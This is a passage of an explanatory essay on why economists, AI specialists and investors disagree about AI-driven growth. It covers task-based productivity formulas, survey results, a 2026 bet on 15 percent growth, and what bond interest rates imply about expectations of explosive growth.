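Starting from historical growth rates usually makes forecasts more accurate. But if all four groups take growth over the last few decades and add a little for AI, their forecasts rest on the same evidence, so their agreement isn't further evidence that growth will stay near historical rates.

Two findings suggest that the starting point mattered a great deal. A separate panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than these respondents did, yet gave nearly the same growth forecasts. Anthropic's economists also surveyed American adults, and the median answers, when put into the company's model, implied growth of roughly 5 percent around 2030. The public in the Karger survey, asked for growth directly, said 2.4 percent. The two surveys used different samples, so the comparison is imperfect, but people may well believe things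 about AI that their growth forecasts don't reflect.

AI developers see new models before anyone else and know better than economists what those models can do, but they have different weaknesses as forecasters. Their companies raise money on the promise of rapid change, and they work in software, where AI has advanced fastest. Someone whose employer's revenue has grown tenfold in a year may easily overestimate how soon hospitals and building firms will change. However, a financial stake does not always make forecasts too high. OpenAI and Anthropic both budgeted for less revenue growth in 2026 than they got.

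The AI specialists in the survey were also much more cautious than Amodei or Douglas. Their overall forecast for this decade matched the economists'. They were more divided about the late 2040s. A quarter of them expected growth of 10 percent or more in that period if progress was rapid.

### One formula with different inputs

Some economists build their forecasts from tasks instead of past growth. The lowest well-known estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and uses a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the share of all costs that those tasks represent, multiplied by the saving on them. In practice, the calculation has four inputs:

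productivity gain = tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

Cunningham lists the values Acemoglu uses: AI could affect 20 percent of American tasks, firms would find it profitable to use on 23 percent of those within ten years, and it would save 27 percent of the labour cost. Multiplying the three gives 1.24 percent. Labour is only about 57 percent of the cost of a task, so the productivity gain over ten years falls to the 0.71 percent in Acemoglu's 2024 draft, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The published version has 0.66 percent. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

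Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with their own reading of the research. Their median estimate is 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. Changing only one input can't produce that gap. Even if AI saved all of the labour cost instead of 27 percent, Acemoglu's estimate would be less than four times as large. The last column of the table shows one hypothetical set of inputs that produces their median.

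| Input | Acemoglu | Hypothetical case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Most of the difference comes from how many tasks AI affects. Acemoglu estimates that it will affect 4.6 percent of all tasks, compared with 30 percent in the hypothetical case. His figure is the product of two shares, 20 percent from a 2023 study of what language models could do at the time and 23 percent from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. Both shares should rise as AI improves and gets cheaper, so his estimate is best read as the effect of using the AI of 2023 more widely.

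The formula also leaves out new tasks and further improvement in work that machines already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismisses both without good arguments. Jones and Tonetti's results give this objection some support, since in their account nearly all the gain from automating a task comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving.

Aghion and Bunel base a second estimate directly on history. If AI matches the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and if it matches that of computers in America around 2000, it will add 0.8. These are reasonable benchmarks, but they assume AI will resemble earlier technologies, so they can't be used to test that assumption.

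### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Cunningham compiled fourteen forecasts and concluded that the forecasters disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect less than a twentieth of tasks, while in Epoch AI's model it automates most of them within two decades. In Korinek and Suh's (2024) model, growth reaches about 18 percent a year if AI can do every task within twenty years. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch AI model, doesn't expect the model's 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years, partly because he thinks it will take longer.

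Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth once firms have adopted it widely, ten times the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast of 0.15 points. The forecasts differ this much even though both groups describe generative AI of roughly the present kind and think it could affect a large part of the economy. Penn Wharton assumes that firms will find only 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI worth automating, which is partly a judgement about costs and adoption.

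Acemoglu uses that 23 percent figure, as does the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe. The European Central Bank's estimate follows his method, and the Bank for International Settlements bases its assumption partly on Goldman Sachs's number. The fourteen forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than fourteen independent ones would, and a single method accounts for a good deal of the clustering among the low ones.

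The survey allows a more direct test because it holds AI fixed within each scenario. Karger and colleagues break down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. About 79 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, 16 percent from disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely the scenarios are. They conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that experts mostly disagree about the economics.

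This result is less decisive than the percentages suggest. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But if rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7 to 20 percent changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress could therefore hardly affect the forecasts of economists who expect it to add so little growth. If some of them had expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the same difference in probabilities would have changed the forecast by almost 4 points.

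Cunningham is probably right about why Acemoglu and Epoch AI disagree so much, but wrong to think that everyone would agree about growth if they agreed about AI. The typical economist still expects growth to stay within historical experience when asked to assume that machines surpass people at most tasks. Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu would see a substantial chance of explosive growth under the same assumption. They disagree with the typical economist about economics, mainly about how long bottlenecks last once machines can do most of the work.

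### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 Benjamin Moll and four other people turned part of this disagreement into a wager. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth (2026)*, the philosopher William MacAskill staked 10,000 dollars, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen 25,000 each, on very fast growth in the United States. Moll staked 40,000 dollars against it and Andrew Ho 200,000. (Alex Imas, who wrote with Moll about double-digit growth, is not a party.)

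MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, a recovery from a slump doesn't count. The population includes only humans, even if statisticians later count AI systems. The bet pays out as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, but if the result is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's third estimate determines the outcome.

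Each dollar bet on fast growth would win four, so that side gains on average if the chance of fast growth is above 20 percent, and Moll's side gains if it is below. Three people were willing to bet on fast growth at these odds and two were willing to bet against it, which is far from a market estimate. A dollar is also worth less to someone who has become richer. If fast growth had made the winners 50 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, and they therefore valued an extra dollar a third less, they would need a chance of about 27 percent to break even. This matters less for MacAskill, who would give his winnings to charity.

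The threshold is half the usual one for explosive growth, and the country passed it during the war, from 1941 to 1943. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4 percent around 2030, would come very close to it. A single fast year would win the bet, so it can't settle whether such growth would last. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older wager with a higher threshold, in which Matthew Barnett wins if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent before 2043. He also wins if world energy consumption does the same, in case GDP statistics miss the change.

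### Interest rates

Many more people bet on future growth when they buy government bonds. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow, and firms that expect huge profits from AI want to borrow too. If investors in general expected a growth explosion, real interest rates (those above inflation) should rise. A common rule in economics is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption per person

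where θ (theta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 percent a year and θ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

Interest rates have been nowhere near that high, which shows that investors have not been counting on explosive growth. Throughout 2025, the US government could borrow for thirty years at roughly 2.5 percent above inflation. That rate had been below zero in 2021, but budget deficits and tighter monetary policy can explain such a rise without AI. It was also above 4 percent in early 2000, during the internet boom.

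Bond investors could still have thought explosive growth quite possible. A bond pays a fixed sum, which would matter little to people who had become enormously rich, so its price depends almost entirely on the futures in which growth stays ordinary. A 20 percent chance of explosive growth can therefore lower the price by at most about 20 percent, which is a small change in the yearly interest rate when spread over thirty years.

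| Chance of an explosion before the bond matures | Most it can add to a 10-year rate | Most it can add to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

More detailed models also predict small effects on the safe interest rate. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics of the AI Transition*, Jessica Wachter describes one in which a large AI boom has a 50 percent chance of occurring in each of two years. She limits it to two years because otherwise growth becomes explosive and the formulas for valuing assets stop working. In a calibration under this assumption, long-run growth averages about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The risk mostly raises the return that investors demand on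 shares.

Bond prices are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within a decade or two. But they can't be used to distinguish a 2 percent chance of explosive growth this century from a 20 percent chance, because the difference in a thirty-year interest rate would be smaller than the rate's ordinary movements within a few years.
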